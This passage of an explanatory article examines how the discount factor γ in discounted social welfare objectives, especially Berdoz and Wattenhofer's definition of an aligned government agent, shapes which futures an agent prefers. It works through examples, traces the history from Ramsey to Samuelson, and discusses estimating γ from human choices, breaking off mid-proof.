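# Exponential discounting of future welfare in AI alignment objectives

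## What a discounted welfare objective says

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists use it to compare the costs and benefits of a policy over many years, and computer scientists use it to build agents that have to trade a reward now against a reward later. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, combines the two uses. Some researchers there define an aligned agent as one that maximises a society's welfare summed over all future time, with later welfare counting for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), determines how much less and is a number of at least 0 and below 1.

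### States, policies and the discounted sum

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

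Suppose an agent decides once a year whether to repair a town's worn water main. If the agent orders the repair, the town's welfare is 3 for a year, while its streets are dug up and its taxes are raised, and then 8 a year with a sound main. If the agent does nothing, the old main works for one more year, and welfare that year is also 8, but by the end of it the main is failing. In each later year, a failing main has a 50% chance of bursting, and once it bursts, the town's welfare stays at 2 permanently.

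Two policies are worth comparing over three years, "repair at once" and "never repair". Under "never repair" the second year brings 8 or 2 with equal probability, so 5 on average. By the third year the main has survived with probability one quarter, which gives an average of 3.5. The discounted sum counts the first year in full, multiplies the second by γ and the third by γ². With γ = 0.9:

| Year | Weight | Repair at once | Weighted | Never repair (expected) | Weighted |
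|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8 | 7.20 | 5 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 8 | 6.48 | 3.5 | 2.84 |
| Sum | | | 16.68 | | 15.34 |

The agent repairs the main. With γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives 9 for repairing and about 11.4 for leaving it alone, so the agent lets the main fail. Both calculations assume the same town and the same judgment of how bad a burst pipe is, and they differ only in γ.

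The value of a policy is the welfare of the next step plus γ times the value of everything after it, and applying this rule repeatedly produces the powers of γ. For the repair, this gives 3 + 0.9 × (8 + 0.9 × 8) = 16.68, as before. Welfare ten steps after the first is multiplied by γ ten times.

Economists more often quote a discount rate, ρ (rho), as a percentage per period. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives the weight on well-being k periods ahead as (1/(1+ρ))^k. The discount factor γ is therefore 1/(1+ρ), and ρ = 1/γ − 1. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent, 0.95 to about 5.3 per cent, and 0.99 to about 1 per cent.

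The effect of these discount factors depends on the length of a step. An agent with a γ of 0.99 is fairly patient if each step is a year. If it acts once a day, the same γ gives welfare a year away a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or about 2.6 per cent. To keep a yearly γ of 0.95 in an agent that acts every month, a designer has to use its twelfth root, about 0.9957, as the monthly γ.

### The Berdoz and Wattenhofer definition

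The town's welfare figures were assumed, but any serious version of the objective has to derive them from the lives of the people in the town. The most explicit attempt is *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, by the computer scientists Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024). It is about an agent that sets tax rates and public spending in place of a parliament. Berdoz and Wattenhofer object that existing measures of alignment work only after the fact, because developers count a system as aligned until it misbehaves. In government, a single disastrous decision would already have done the damage by then. They therefore want a standard that people can check in advance, which requires writing the objective down.

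Each member i of a society has a utility function u_i, which assigns a number to every social state, with higher numbers for states the person prefers. A social state is the condition of everyone in the society and their surroundings, so a person's utility can depend on their neighbours' poverty as well as their own income. All utilities lie between a fixed minimum, U_min, and a fixed maximum, U_max, so nobody can be infinitely satisfied or infinitely miserable.

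Next they combine the N individual numbers into one, with a formula called the power mean:

W_q(s) = [ (u_1(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N ]^(1/q)

The parameter q sets how much inequality matters. At q = 1, the formula is the plain average, which is the utilitarian rule. At q = 0, it is the geometric mean, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer call Nash social welfare. As q falls towards minus infinity, social welfare approaches the utility of the worst-off person. If three citizens have utilities of 2, 6 and 10 in one state and 5, 5 and 5 in another, the utilitarian rule ranks the unequal state higher, by 6 to 5. The worst-off rule ranks the equal state higher, by 5 to 2, and so does the geometric mean, by 5 to about 4.9.

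A designer cannot choose q freely, because the choice depends on how people's utilities can be compared. Averaging requires that a unit of gain to one person be comparable with a unit of gain to another, and the worst-off rule requires comparable levels of satisfaction. If utilities cannot be compared between people at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and no rule meets the modest conditions that Berdoz and Wattenhofer impose, which include counting everyone alike and respecting unanimous preferences. They reasonably treat the question of which comparisons are legitimate as philosophy and leave it outside their paper, so q remains unspecified even before the definition accounts for time.

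Time enters through γ. The agent starts in some state s and follows a policy π. The value of the policy is

𝒲^π(s) = E[ W_q(s₁) + γ W_q(s₂) + γ² W_q(s₃) + … ]

where s₁ is the first state the agent's action brings about, s₂ the one after it, and E is the average over everything chance might do. The first state reached has weight γ⁰, which is 1, just as the first year had in the town. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call this quantity the expected future discounted social welfare; discounted social welfare is a convenient short name. An autonomous agent is aligned, on their definition, if and only if it always takes actions that maximise it.

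They then show that this quantity is the ordinary value function of a Markov decision process whose reward is the expected social welfare of the next state. The proof is short, but the result is useful because decades of theory about Markov decision processes then apply to alignment defined this way.

Because the definition uses "if and only if", choosing γ partly determines what "aligned" means. An engineer can adjust γ in a game-playing program until it plays well, because there is a score outside the formula to check against. Here the formula itself is the standard, so changing γ changes which agents count as misaligned. At γ = 0.9, that is an agent that lets the town's main fail, while at γ = 0.5 it is one that repairs it.

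### Impatience and infinite sums

Berdoz and Wattenhofer explicitly give one reason for multiplying by γ, which is to model the fact that humans prefer immediate reward. This is a psychological claim that evidence about people can support or contradict.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility as such. In the formula, γ represents only pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Someone who takes £100 today over £110 next year may doubt that the £110 will arrive. The transition probabilities over which the agent averages already account for that doubt. Tastes might also change in the meantime, but the definition holds utilities fixed. A designer who measured how strongly people prefer immediate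 reward and set γ to reflect all of that preference would discount for the same uncertainty twice.

The discount factor γ also does not reflect how individuals differ in impatience. It multiplies social welfare after the power mean has combined everyone's utilities, so the same γ applies to patient and impatient people.

The other reason for discounting is mathematical. It keeps the total finite when welfare is summed over an endless future. Without discounting, a town with a welfare of 8 every year for ever has an infinite total, and so does a town with a welfare of 2, so an agent that compares the two totals has no basis for preferring the first. With γ below 1, the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), so discounted social welfare always lies between U_min/(1−γ) and U_max/(1−γ). If utilities run from 1 to 10, the total lies between 10 and 100 for γ = 0.9 and between 100 and 1,000 for γ =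 0.99. Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not offer this as a motive for discounting, but they use these bounds throughout their proofs, including the proof of how accurate the agent's world model (its estimate of the transition probabilities) has to be.

This argument does not depend on human impatience. It supports using some γ below 1 but does not help choose which one, since 0.5 and 0.999999 both produce finite sums.

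Discounting is not the only way to avoid an infinite total. Frank Ramsey faced the same problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he asked how much of its income a nation should save. According to HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*, a discount factor would have solved it, but he refused to use one in his main argument. Instead, he assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that a community can reach or approach, which he called Bliss, and added up the amounts by which actual enjoyment falls short of it. If the community saves enough, the gap closes and the total shortfall is finite, so the best plan is the one that minimizes it. This method requires an upper limit on enjoyment and a way to reach or approach it, which not every problem has. Still, it shows that needing finite sums does not by itself commit anyone to caring less about later people.

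The psychological and mathematical reasons for discounting are easy to confuse because both are used to justify γ. A designer who needs γ below 1 for the sum to converge may choose 0.95 and, when questioned, cite human impatience. But convergence doesn't require 0.95 specifically, and if impatience is the reason, the designer needs evidence that people discount welfare at about 5 per cent a step.

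### A society that never changes

Berdoz and Wattenhofer state most of their assumptions openly. They assume that the members of the society, their utility functions and the rule for combining utilities stay the same over time. The utility scale also keeps its meaning, so a utility of 6 next century stands for the same satisfaction as a utility of 6 today. They say these assumptions are meant to make the promise of alignment well defined, since an agent can hardly guarantee to serve interests that keep changing. They also assume that citizens can observe and evaluate entire social states when they report their utilities. They list this assumption and the fixed preferences among the limitations of their work, and they concede that it is unclear how to model evolving preferences.

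Full observation demands a lot of citizens, because anyone who reports a utility for a proposed budget has to judge the state of the whole society under it, including hospitals in distant regions. Fixed utilities also leave out how a governing agent's own policies on schooling or broadcasting could change what people want.

The discounted sum assumes that total value is the weighted sum of welfare at each step. Frederick and colleagues explain that a steady life and a turbulent one with the same discounted total therefore count as equal, even if people prefer one to the other. In the economists' version, yesterday's consumption also has no effect on today's enjoyment, although the economist Paul Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday can be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's version can account for this effect, because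 a designer can include yesterday's consumption in the description of today's state, but the indifference to the overall pattern of welfare over a life is harder to remove.

The fixed population is the assumption with the largest consequences. The objective sums the utilities of the same N people over infinitely many steps. Read literally, this means nobody dies and nobody is born. People not yet born have no utility function in the formula, so they have no weight in the result, whatever the value of γ. A designer who raises γ towards 1 to help future generations instead gives more weight to the far future of the present population.

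Older versions of the model are less restrictive. Ramsey also assumed a community of constant size, but one made up of successive generations who share one system of preferences. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the form now standard in economics, in which the planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date. Population size is given, so a policy cannot change how many people there will be, but the sum includes the well-being of the people alive in 2150. One could similarly repair the newer definition by treating the N members as places in society that successive people occupy, but only if each newcomer has the predecessor's utility function.

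The literal reading also makes impatience look like a better reason for discounting than it is. If the same people live through every step, γ describes how they trade their own present against their own future, so it seems natural to base γ on their preferences. Across a century of real government, however, the people who wait are not the people who benefit. Whether anyone's impatience justifies discounting the welfare of later people is an ethical question that can't be settled by the formula.

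### From Ramsey to Samuelson

Economists had explained impatience in several ways before anyone reduced it to a single number. Frederick and colleagues trace the subject to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 attributed a society's willingness to save to a mixture of motives. The wish to leave something to others and the habit of self-restraint encouraged saving, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure discouraged it. As an example of the effect of uncertainty, he noted that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added that people systematically underestimate their future wants. Irving Fisher's 1930 account still listed several such factors, including fashion.

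Ramsey left discounting out of his main theory and called it "ethically indefensible", a product of weak imagination. Without discounting, his rule implied that a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Later in the paper he worked out what happens when a community discounts future utility at a constant rate. His example was a rate of about three quarters of a per cent a year, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.9926 per year. At that rate, utility now counts for roughly twice as much as utility a century later and four times as much as utility two centuries later.

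Ramsey spoke differently in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private society to which he belonged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) contrasts the talk with Ramsey's paper and reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk and was concerned with the public one in the paper. If Akao is right, Ramsey separated personal and public discount rates, whereas Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify the γ of a public objective by the preferences of private persons.

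Samuelson's 1937 paper gave the model its modern form. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he was looking for a way to measure the utility of income, and that he brought in choices over time because they force a person to compare differences in utility. He kept the discount rate constant "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone really maximises a discounted sum of utility. He also wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

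*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* says that Ramsey and Samuelson both disowned any normative reading of the formula. That is correct, though their positions differ. Ramsey thought it was wrong to discount the welfare of a community, while Samuelson did not claim that his exercise had any ethical significance, for or against discounting. Neither position supports writing γ into the definition of a good government.

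Economists quickly adopted the model anyway, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest. No body of evidence supported it. Later theorists defended the constant rate by arguing that it keeps a person's plans consistent over time. That argument doesn't favour any particular constant rate, since a rate of zero would also keep plans consistent.

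### Welfare and money

The resemblance to compound interest has misled people into inferring γ from an interest rate, which Ramsey warned against in 1928. If someone can borrow and lend at a rate r, £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year are worth the same to them, because they can always exchange one for the other. Their discount rate for money must therefore be r. Their discount rate for utility may be quite different, because an extra pound does not bring the same utility at every level of spending. Samuelson used separate symbols for the two rates. In his model, as Fievet reconstructs it, a person spends at an even pace only when the two rates are equal. Samuelson suggested that an experimenter might find the utility rate by looking for the interest rate at which a person spends evenly.

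Greaves makes the same distinction for public decisions. The discount factor for consumption is the most consumption a society should be willing to give up today for one more unit at a later date. It depends only partly on the weight given to later well-being. Suppose that people will be twice as rich in thirty years, and that doubling someone's income halves the good that an extra pound does them. A planner with no pure time preference, who gives later and present welfare the same weight, will still value a pound in thirty years at half a pound today, which is a discount rate on money of about 2.3 per cent a year.

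If a designer takes this 2.3 per cent from a government manual and enters it as ρ in a discounted welfare objective, the yearly γ is about 0.977, and welfare thirty years away has half the weight of welfare today. The utility functions in the objective already account for the fact that richer people gain less from an extra pound. The agent would therefore halve the value of a pound received in thirty years twice, once because the recipient is richer and again because it arrives later. It would spend a pound today only if that brought people at least four pounds in thirty years, even though two should be enough.

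## Working out which futures a discount factor favours

Converting the discount factor γ into years shows how differently three agents with factors of 0.95, 0.977 and 0.99 would govern. This is hard to see from the factors alone because all three are close to 1.

### Half-life, horizon and the weight of the far future

Once the length of a step is fixed, the half-life is the number of steps after which welfare counts half as much as it does now. It solves γ^h = 1/2, which gives

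h = ln 0.5 / ln γ

The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). A constant level of welfare that lasts forever has the same discounted total as that level has over 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting. The weights after the first T steps are the original series times γ^T, so their share of the total weight is γ^T.

| Yearly γ | Discount rate | Half-life | Effective horizon | Weight beyond 50 years | Weight beyond 100 years |
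|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 6.6 years | 10 years | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 13.5 years | 20 years | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 69 years | 100 years | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 years | 1,000 years | 95.1% | 90.5% |

Small differences in γ matter more the closer γ is to 1. A designer who rounds 0.995 down to 0.99 halves the effective horizon, from 200 years to 100. At the other end of the table, an agent with a γ of 0.9 places only about one part in 38,000 of the total weight on welfare after the next century, so that welfare has practically no effect on its objective.

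Welfare beyond the effective horizon still counts, although the word "horizon" suggests otherwise. With a γ of 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 years, and about 36 per cent of the weight lies beyond year 20. For any γ close to 1, that share is about 37 per cent.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, often choose γ by its horizon. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) tested nine discount factors with horizons from 2 to 512 steps, roughly doubling each time, as well as no discounting. When agents collected 40 rewards scattered over a grid, the best γ was about 0.938 (a horizon of 16 steps) if the rewards were tightly clustered and about 0.969 (32 steps) if they were more spread out. In another task, with a large prize that vanished after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. They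 could identify a best γ because they scored every agent by the rewards it actually collected, an outside check that discounted social welfare lacks.

### Step length

A γ of 0.99 has a half-life of 69 years for an agent that acts yearly and 69 days for one that acts daily. If engineers upgrade a yearly planner to act every day and leave γ at 0.99, they change its objective, even though nobody asked them to. Before the upgrade, 60 per cent of the weight lay more than fifty years ahead. Afterwards, less than 3 per cent lies more than one year ahead. To keep the objective the same, they would need to replace 0.99 with its 365th root, about 0.99997.

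Steps of uneven length cause more trouble. If an agent discounts once per decision, and makes decisions monthly in quiet times and daily in an emergency, then a quiet year contains 12 steps and a year of emergency contains 365. With a γ of 0.99 per decision, welfare has a weight of 0.89 after a quiet year and 0.026 after a year of emergency. The agent would care far less about the aftermath of a crisis than about the aftermath of an ordinary year, even though nobody chose that preference. Discounting by elapsed time avoids this.

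### Switch points

Half-lives describe how quickly the weights on future welfare fall. To predict what an agent will do, a designer needs to compare courses of action and find the switch point, the value of γ at which the agent is indifferent between two of them. The agent's choice changes when γ crosses that value.

In the town with the worn water main, repairing the main brings 5 less welfare than neglecting it in the first year, 3 more in the second and 4.5 more in the third. Over these three years, the discounted difference is −5 + 3γ + 4.5γ², which is zero at the switch point, a γ of about 0.77. If the calculation includes all later years, the switch point falls to about 0.55, because a sound main keeps bringing 8 a year while the average under neglect falls towards 2. Cutting the sum off early therefore makes neglect look better than it is, in addition to any effect of γ.

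For a choice with longer consequences, suppose that a dry region can pump its groundwater freely or ration it. Pumping (course A) gives a welfare of 10 for 20 years and 2 for ever after. Rationing (course B) gives 6 for ever. The discounted totals are

A = (10 − 8γ²⁰) / (1−γ)

B = 6 / (1−γ)

so the agent pumps when 10 − 8γ²⁰ is more than 6, which means when γ²⁰ is below one half. The switch point is the twentieth root of one half, about 0.966, or a discount rate of about 3.5 per cent a year. With a γ of 0.95 pumping scores 143 and rationing 120. With a γ of 0.99 pumping scores 346 and rationing 600. An agent set to 0.96 drains the aquifer and an agent set to 0.97 preserves it.

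The switch point here is exactly the γ with a half-life of 20 years. That is because the yearly gain from pumping (4) equals the yearly loss afterwards (also 4). More generally, if a course brings a gain of g in each of the next T years and then a loss of l in every year after that, its switch point is

γ = ( g / (g + l) )^(1/T)

and an agent with a lower γ takes the gain. Delay is powerful in this formula. If the aquifer lasted 100 years instead of 20, the switch point would be about 0.993, and an agent with a γ of 0.99 would now pump.

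For any γ below 1 and any gain, however small, the agent will accept a permanent catastrophe in return for the gain if the catastrophe is far enough away. This is because the definition caps everyone's utility, which limits how large the loss can be. Suppose a society has a permanent welfare of 6, and a policy would raise it to 6.1 for some years and then drop it to 0 for ever. An agent with a γ of 0.95 accepts the policy if the drop is at least 81 years away, and an agent with a γ of 0.99 accepts it if the drop is at least 410 years away.

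### A collapse sixty years away

The same arithmetic is awkward for safety because it can lead an agent to prefer a future that ends in collapse to one that stays good for ever. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95 a year, so that the highest possible discounted social welfare is 20. A future with sixty perfect years, in which everyone has a utility of 1, followed by a utility of 0 for everyone for ever, scores 20 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), or about 19.08, which is 95 per cent of the maximum. A society with a welfare of 0.95 in every year for ever scores 19.0, so an agent that must choose between the two will choose the future that collapses.

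Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose a safeguard that might seem to rule this out. They doubt that anyone can build a world model accurate enough for an agent to maximise social welfare reliably, so they also define a weaker standard, the safe policy. A designer picks a threshold ω, between the lowest and highest possible discounted social welfare, and a tolerated probability of error, δ. Each state has a best achievable total, which is the highest discounted social welfare that any policy could achieve from there. A policy is safe if, in every state and for every action it might choose, the expected best achievable total of the next state is at least ω, with probability at least 1 − δ. A state from which no policy can achieve ω is a "destructive state", however pleasant it may be at first.

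To make an existing policy safe, they filter its actions. The policy can be a black box, such as one built on a large language model. The filter uses the world model to estimate the value of each action and permits only those with an estimate of at least U_max + γω plus a margin for error. Since the next step can contribute at most U_max to an action's value, a value of at least U_max + γω means that what comes after that step must be worth at least ω. If no action passes, the agent stops acting.

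Suppose that ω is set high, at 18 out of 20. An agent considers an action that will bring about a perfect state, from which the best available future is sixty more perfect years and then nothing. The action might, for example, commit the society to a technology that nobody can later abandon. The best achievable total from that state is 19.08, which is above 18, so the state isn't destructive under the definition. The action's value is about 19.1, and the filter's cut-off is 18.1 plus the margin. The agent can therefore lock in the collapse unless the margin is larger than about 1.

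The filter also applies at every later state. With 45 perfect years left, the best achievable total is 18.01. With 44 left it is 17.9, so the filter blocks any action that leads there and the agent stops (a little earlier if the margin for error is large). But this happens about fifteen years after the decision that mattered. Berdoz and Wattenhofer add a guarantee that if the agent stops, the society is very probably not in a destructive state at that moment. That guarantee holds here, even though the society has only 45 years left and can no longer avoid destruction.

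They normally require utilities to be above zero and allow zero only in special cases such as the utilitarian average, so the example uses that average. The collapse is a permanent state in which everybody has the lowest possible utility. It is not strictly an extinction, because their society always has the same members.

No flaw in their proof produces this result. The threshold ω is an amount of discounted welfare, so the effect of γ carries over to it:

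| Yearly γ | Score of sixty perfect years, then nothing (share of maximum) | Perfect years before a collapse that suffice for a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 95.4% | 45 |
| 0.99 | 45.3% | 230 |
| 0.999 | 5.8% | 2,302 |

Raising ω is a poor remedy. With a γ of 0.95, the threshold would have to be above 19.08 to exclude the sixty-year collapse, and it would then also exclude a society with a permanent welfare of 0.95, which most people would be delighted to live in. Even at 18, the definition classes a permanent welfare of 0.89 as destructive but accepts perfect welfare that ends after sixty years. A higher γ helps, as the table shows, but requires a more accurate world model. A designer could instead add a separate rule that welfare must not fall below some floor at any future date, since no choice of ω implies such a rule.

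### A goal the planner never reaches

In the groundwater case the agent takes a benefit early and leaves the harm for later. Discounting can also make an agent put off a worthwhile task forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from robotics. A robot moves along a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, and its goal is position 5. It can move one place up or down, and an attempt to move below 0 leaves it at 0. A move from position *n* costs *n* + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal therefore costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and there are no further costs after that.

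A robot that keeps trying to move down from 0 stays there and incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever. Its total undiscounted cost is infinite, but its discounted cost is only 1/(1−γ). The walk to the goal has a discounted cost of 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. With a γ of 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs 11.43, so the optimal plan is to stay at 0 for ever. With a γ of 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs 13.11, so the robot goes to the goal. The optimal plan changes at a γ of about 0.916.

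The robot's choice also depends on where it starts. With the same γ of 0.9, a robot starting at position 1 goes back to 0 and stays there, while one starting at position 2 continues to the goal, because from there continuing gives a higher discounted return than retreating. A government agent could behave in the same way with a reform whose harms grow for some years before they disappear. It would finish a reform that its predecessors had half completed but would never begin one itself, and both choices would be optimal under its own objective.

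Georgiev and colleagues also prove more generally that whenever a planning problem has both a route to the goal and a loop that avoids it, some costs and discount factor make the loop optimal. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. They call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" that may be acceptable in financial markets, where the future is highly unpredictable, but is dangerous for robots. They concede that a carefully chosen discount factor could avoid the problem, but they prefer to have the process end at the goal or to minimise the average cost per step, one of several criteria that don't use γ.

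Their example depends on the fact that the robot receives only penalties. Discounting shrinks later penalties, so it favours delay. When the agent instead earns a reward at the end of a task, delay shrinks the reward, so discounting favours speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper about getting systems to reason in fewer steps, gives an example with three policies. Two always succeed, one in fewer steps on average, and the third succeeds only with some probability p. Without discounting, the two reliable policies tie. When γ is below 1 but above a certain threshold between p and 1, the quicker reliable policy is best, so a γ slightly below 1 breaks the tie in favour of speed without reducing accuracy. Most policies for a society bring both harms and benefits, so whether a lower γ makes the agent hurry or stall depends on which come first.

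### Choices that switch more than once

In all the cases so far, the agent makes the impatient choice when γ is below a single switch point and the patient choice when γ is above it. If this were always so, a designer could test an agent at a low γ and a high γ and, if it chose the same course both times, conclude that γ made no difference.

Samiei and colleagues show that an agent can make the same choice at two discount factors but a different one at values between them. In their "hazard fork", an agent can go left and receive 10 at once, or go right and receive 0, then 50, then −50. Going right has a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. A very impatient agent goes left because it will not wait for the 50. A moderately patient agent goes right because it values the 50 and discounts most of the harm that follows. A very patient agent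 goes left because it counts the harm almost in full. Tests at 0.2 and 0.9 would both give "left" and miss the range in which the agent accepts the hazard.

Whether the range includes factors that anyone would use for a government again depends on the step length. If each step is a decade, the two switch points are equivalent to yearly factors of about 0.88 and 0.97, so yearly factors of 0.9 and 0.95 both fall within the range.

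A designer can work out in advance the most switch points there could be by subtracting one course's welfare from the other's at each step and counting how often the difference changes sign. By Descartes' rule of signs, there can be no more switch points than sign changes. For the groundwater, the difference is +4 for twenty years and −4 from then on, so it changes sign once, and the switch point at 0.966 is the only one. For the hazard fork, the differences are +10, −50 and +50, so the sign changes twice and there can be up to two switch points.

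Real agents choose among many policies, and a classical theorem covers that case too. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that if a Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many segments, each with a single policy that is optimal throughout it. This is because there are only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and the discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios that are not identical can cross only finitely often. One policy, called Blackwell optimal, is therefore optimal for every γ between the last point where the optimal policy changes and 1.

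Pitera and Stettner assume, for simplicity, that every state can lead to every other in a single step. A permanent collapse breaks that assumption, but the argument about ratios of polynomials doesn't depend on it. The restriction to finitely many states is more serious. Pitera and Stettner note that counterexamples exist for infinitely many states without further conditions, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer regard most natural state spaces as infinite. Even in a finite model, the theorem doesn't give the location of the last switch point. If the groundwater lasted a thousand years, the switch point would be about 0.9993. Setting γ "close enough to 1" therefore requires knowing how long the slowest consequence takes to arrive. A higher γ may also give the agent more reason to gain power.

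The theorem in this form also requires that the agent average over chance, as the definition of discounted social welfare does. A cautious designer might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Pitera and Stettner analyse one common way of doing this and find that the best policy may change from step to step even though the world does not, because γ shrinks the stakes of later gambles. At step n the agent acts as though its original risk aversion were multiplied by γ^n. With a γ of 0.95, less than 5 per cent of that aversion remains after sixty years, so an agent built to avoid disasters would be nearly indifferent to risk by the time of the collapse in the earlier example.

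### Comparisons that no discount factor reverses

For some pairs of policies, the choice of γ makes no difference. The obvious case is when one policy is at least as good as the other at every step. More generally, if the running total of one policy's undiscounted lead over the other never falls below zero, that policy wins for every γ below 1, because the discounted difference between the two equals (1−γ) times the discounted sum of the running totals, none of which is negative. Pumping groundwater fails this test. It is 80 ahead after 20 years, loses 4 a year from then on and falls behind after year 40, so whether it is favoured depends on γ.

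The philosopher Toby Ord sets out a framework for larger comparisons of this kind in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time and takes the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. He gives later value full weight and avoids infinite totals by assuming that the future ends at some date, however distant. He then examines how much the area changes when people alter the curve in simple ways.

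Not all of Ord's results hold under discounting. He considers an "advancement", which makes everything happen a little sooner. If the end of humanity also comes sooner, for example because a dangerous technology causes it, Ord finds that an advancement makes the future worse, provided that life now is worth having. Its only effect is to skip some time at the present level of welfare. Discounting can reverse this result. Suppose that welfare would be 5 a year for 50 years and 10 a year for the next 950, after which humanity ends. Moving everything forward by a year reduces total undiscounted welfare by 5. Society gains 5 when the better period starts a year early and loses 10 when the end comes a year early, about 950 years later. An agent with any γ below about 0.9993 discounts the later loss enough to favour the advancement.

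Two of Ord's other changes can be compared without that difficulty. An "enhancement" raises value at every future moment by the same proportion, say 1 per cent. A reduction in near-term existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, raises the probability that the future happens. In his example, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 per cent, a factor of 1.0125. Ord observes that both changes multiply the value of the entire future, so the one with the larger factor is better. Here the reduction in risk is better, because its factor is 1.0125 and the enhancement's is 1.01.

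Ord makes this comparison without discounting, but it extends easily to any weighting of future years, exponential or otherwise. If D is the weighted total, the enhancement raises the expected value of D by 1 per cent and the better chance of survival raises it by 1.25 per cent. The ratio between these gains is the same for any weights, as long as D is positive. If the two policies cost the same and the estimates are right, people who disagree completely about γ should therefore still agree on which to choose.

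The conditions are demanding. The catastrophe has to threaten in the near term, so that survival affects all the years that count, and it has to leave almost nothing of value behind. Ord treats what remains as zero and notes that if a tenth remained, the benefit of preventing the catastrophe would fall by only 10 per cent. The enhancement has to start now and last for ever. Ord thinks that many proposed enhancements fail this condition, because someone else would have made the same improvement later. If a 5 per cent enhancement would otherwise have happened 50 years later, making it now adds 5 per cent to the first 50 years and nothing afterwards. With constant welfare, this is worth more than the 1.25 per cent from better survival only when γ is below about 0.994.

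## Estimating a discount factor from human choices

In the groundwater example, the agent drained the aquifer when γ was 0.96 but preserved it when γ was 0.97. A designer who justifies γ by human impatience therefore needs to know how impatient people are to within about one percentage point. Researchers have tried to measure this since the 1970s, but their estimates are far less precise than that.

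### From a choice to a number

Most experiments offer people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. A single answer gives only a bound. Suppose that Ana would rather have £100 today than £103 in a year. If every extra pound adds the same amount of welfare, her yearly γ must be below 100/103, or 0.971. To narrow the range, the experimenter shows her a list in which the later sum rises from row to row, and looks for the row where she switches. If she is willing to wait for £107, her γ is above 100/107, or 0.935. A finer list might show that she is indifferent between £100 today and £105 in a year. This is her indifference point, and it gives

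100 = γ × 105, so γ ≈ 0.952

For a delay of t years, the yearly γ is the t-th root of the sooner sum divided by the later one.

The experimenter could also ask Ana what sum in a year would be as good as £100 now. Frederick and colleagues call this a matching task. It finds the indifference point with one question and does not suggest an answer to her. However, many people seem to apply a rule of thumb. When asked what sum in n years is as good as $100 today, people very often say $100 times n. Lists of choices have a different weakness, because the first pair influences later answers. Someone first offered $100 now or $103 next year is later more likely to choose to wait for $120 than someone first offered $100 now or $140 next year.

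The calculation for Ana treats pounds as units of welfare. If welfare instead rises with the square root of the sum she spends, £105 is only about 2.5 per cent better than £100, and her γ is √(100/105), or 0.976. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) shows that the size of this correction depends on how she thinks about the rest of her spending. The correction applies in full if she considers the £100 in isolation. If she sees it as a small addition to a large budget, each extra pound adds nearly the same welfare, and γ returns to about 0.952. The same answer from Ana therefore implies a half-life of 28 years in the first case and 14 years in the second. The switch point for the groundwater, 0.966, lies between the two values of γ.

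### What a constant γ can express

If people discounted welfare exponentially, one well-designed question would be enough to estimate a person's discount factor, γ. The same γ would describe their choices between today and next week and between 2040 and 2050, for small sums and large ones. An exponential discounter prefers to receive a reward sooner, and each extra year of delay removes the same proportion of its value.

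It also makes her choices time-consistent. The proof takes two lines:

1. Viewed from date t, welfare at date s has a weight of γ^(s−t), and welfare d steps later has a weight of γ^(s+d−t).
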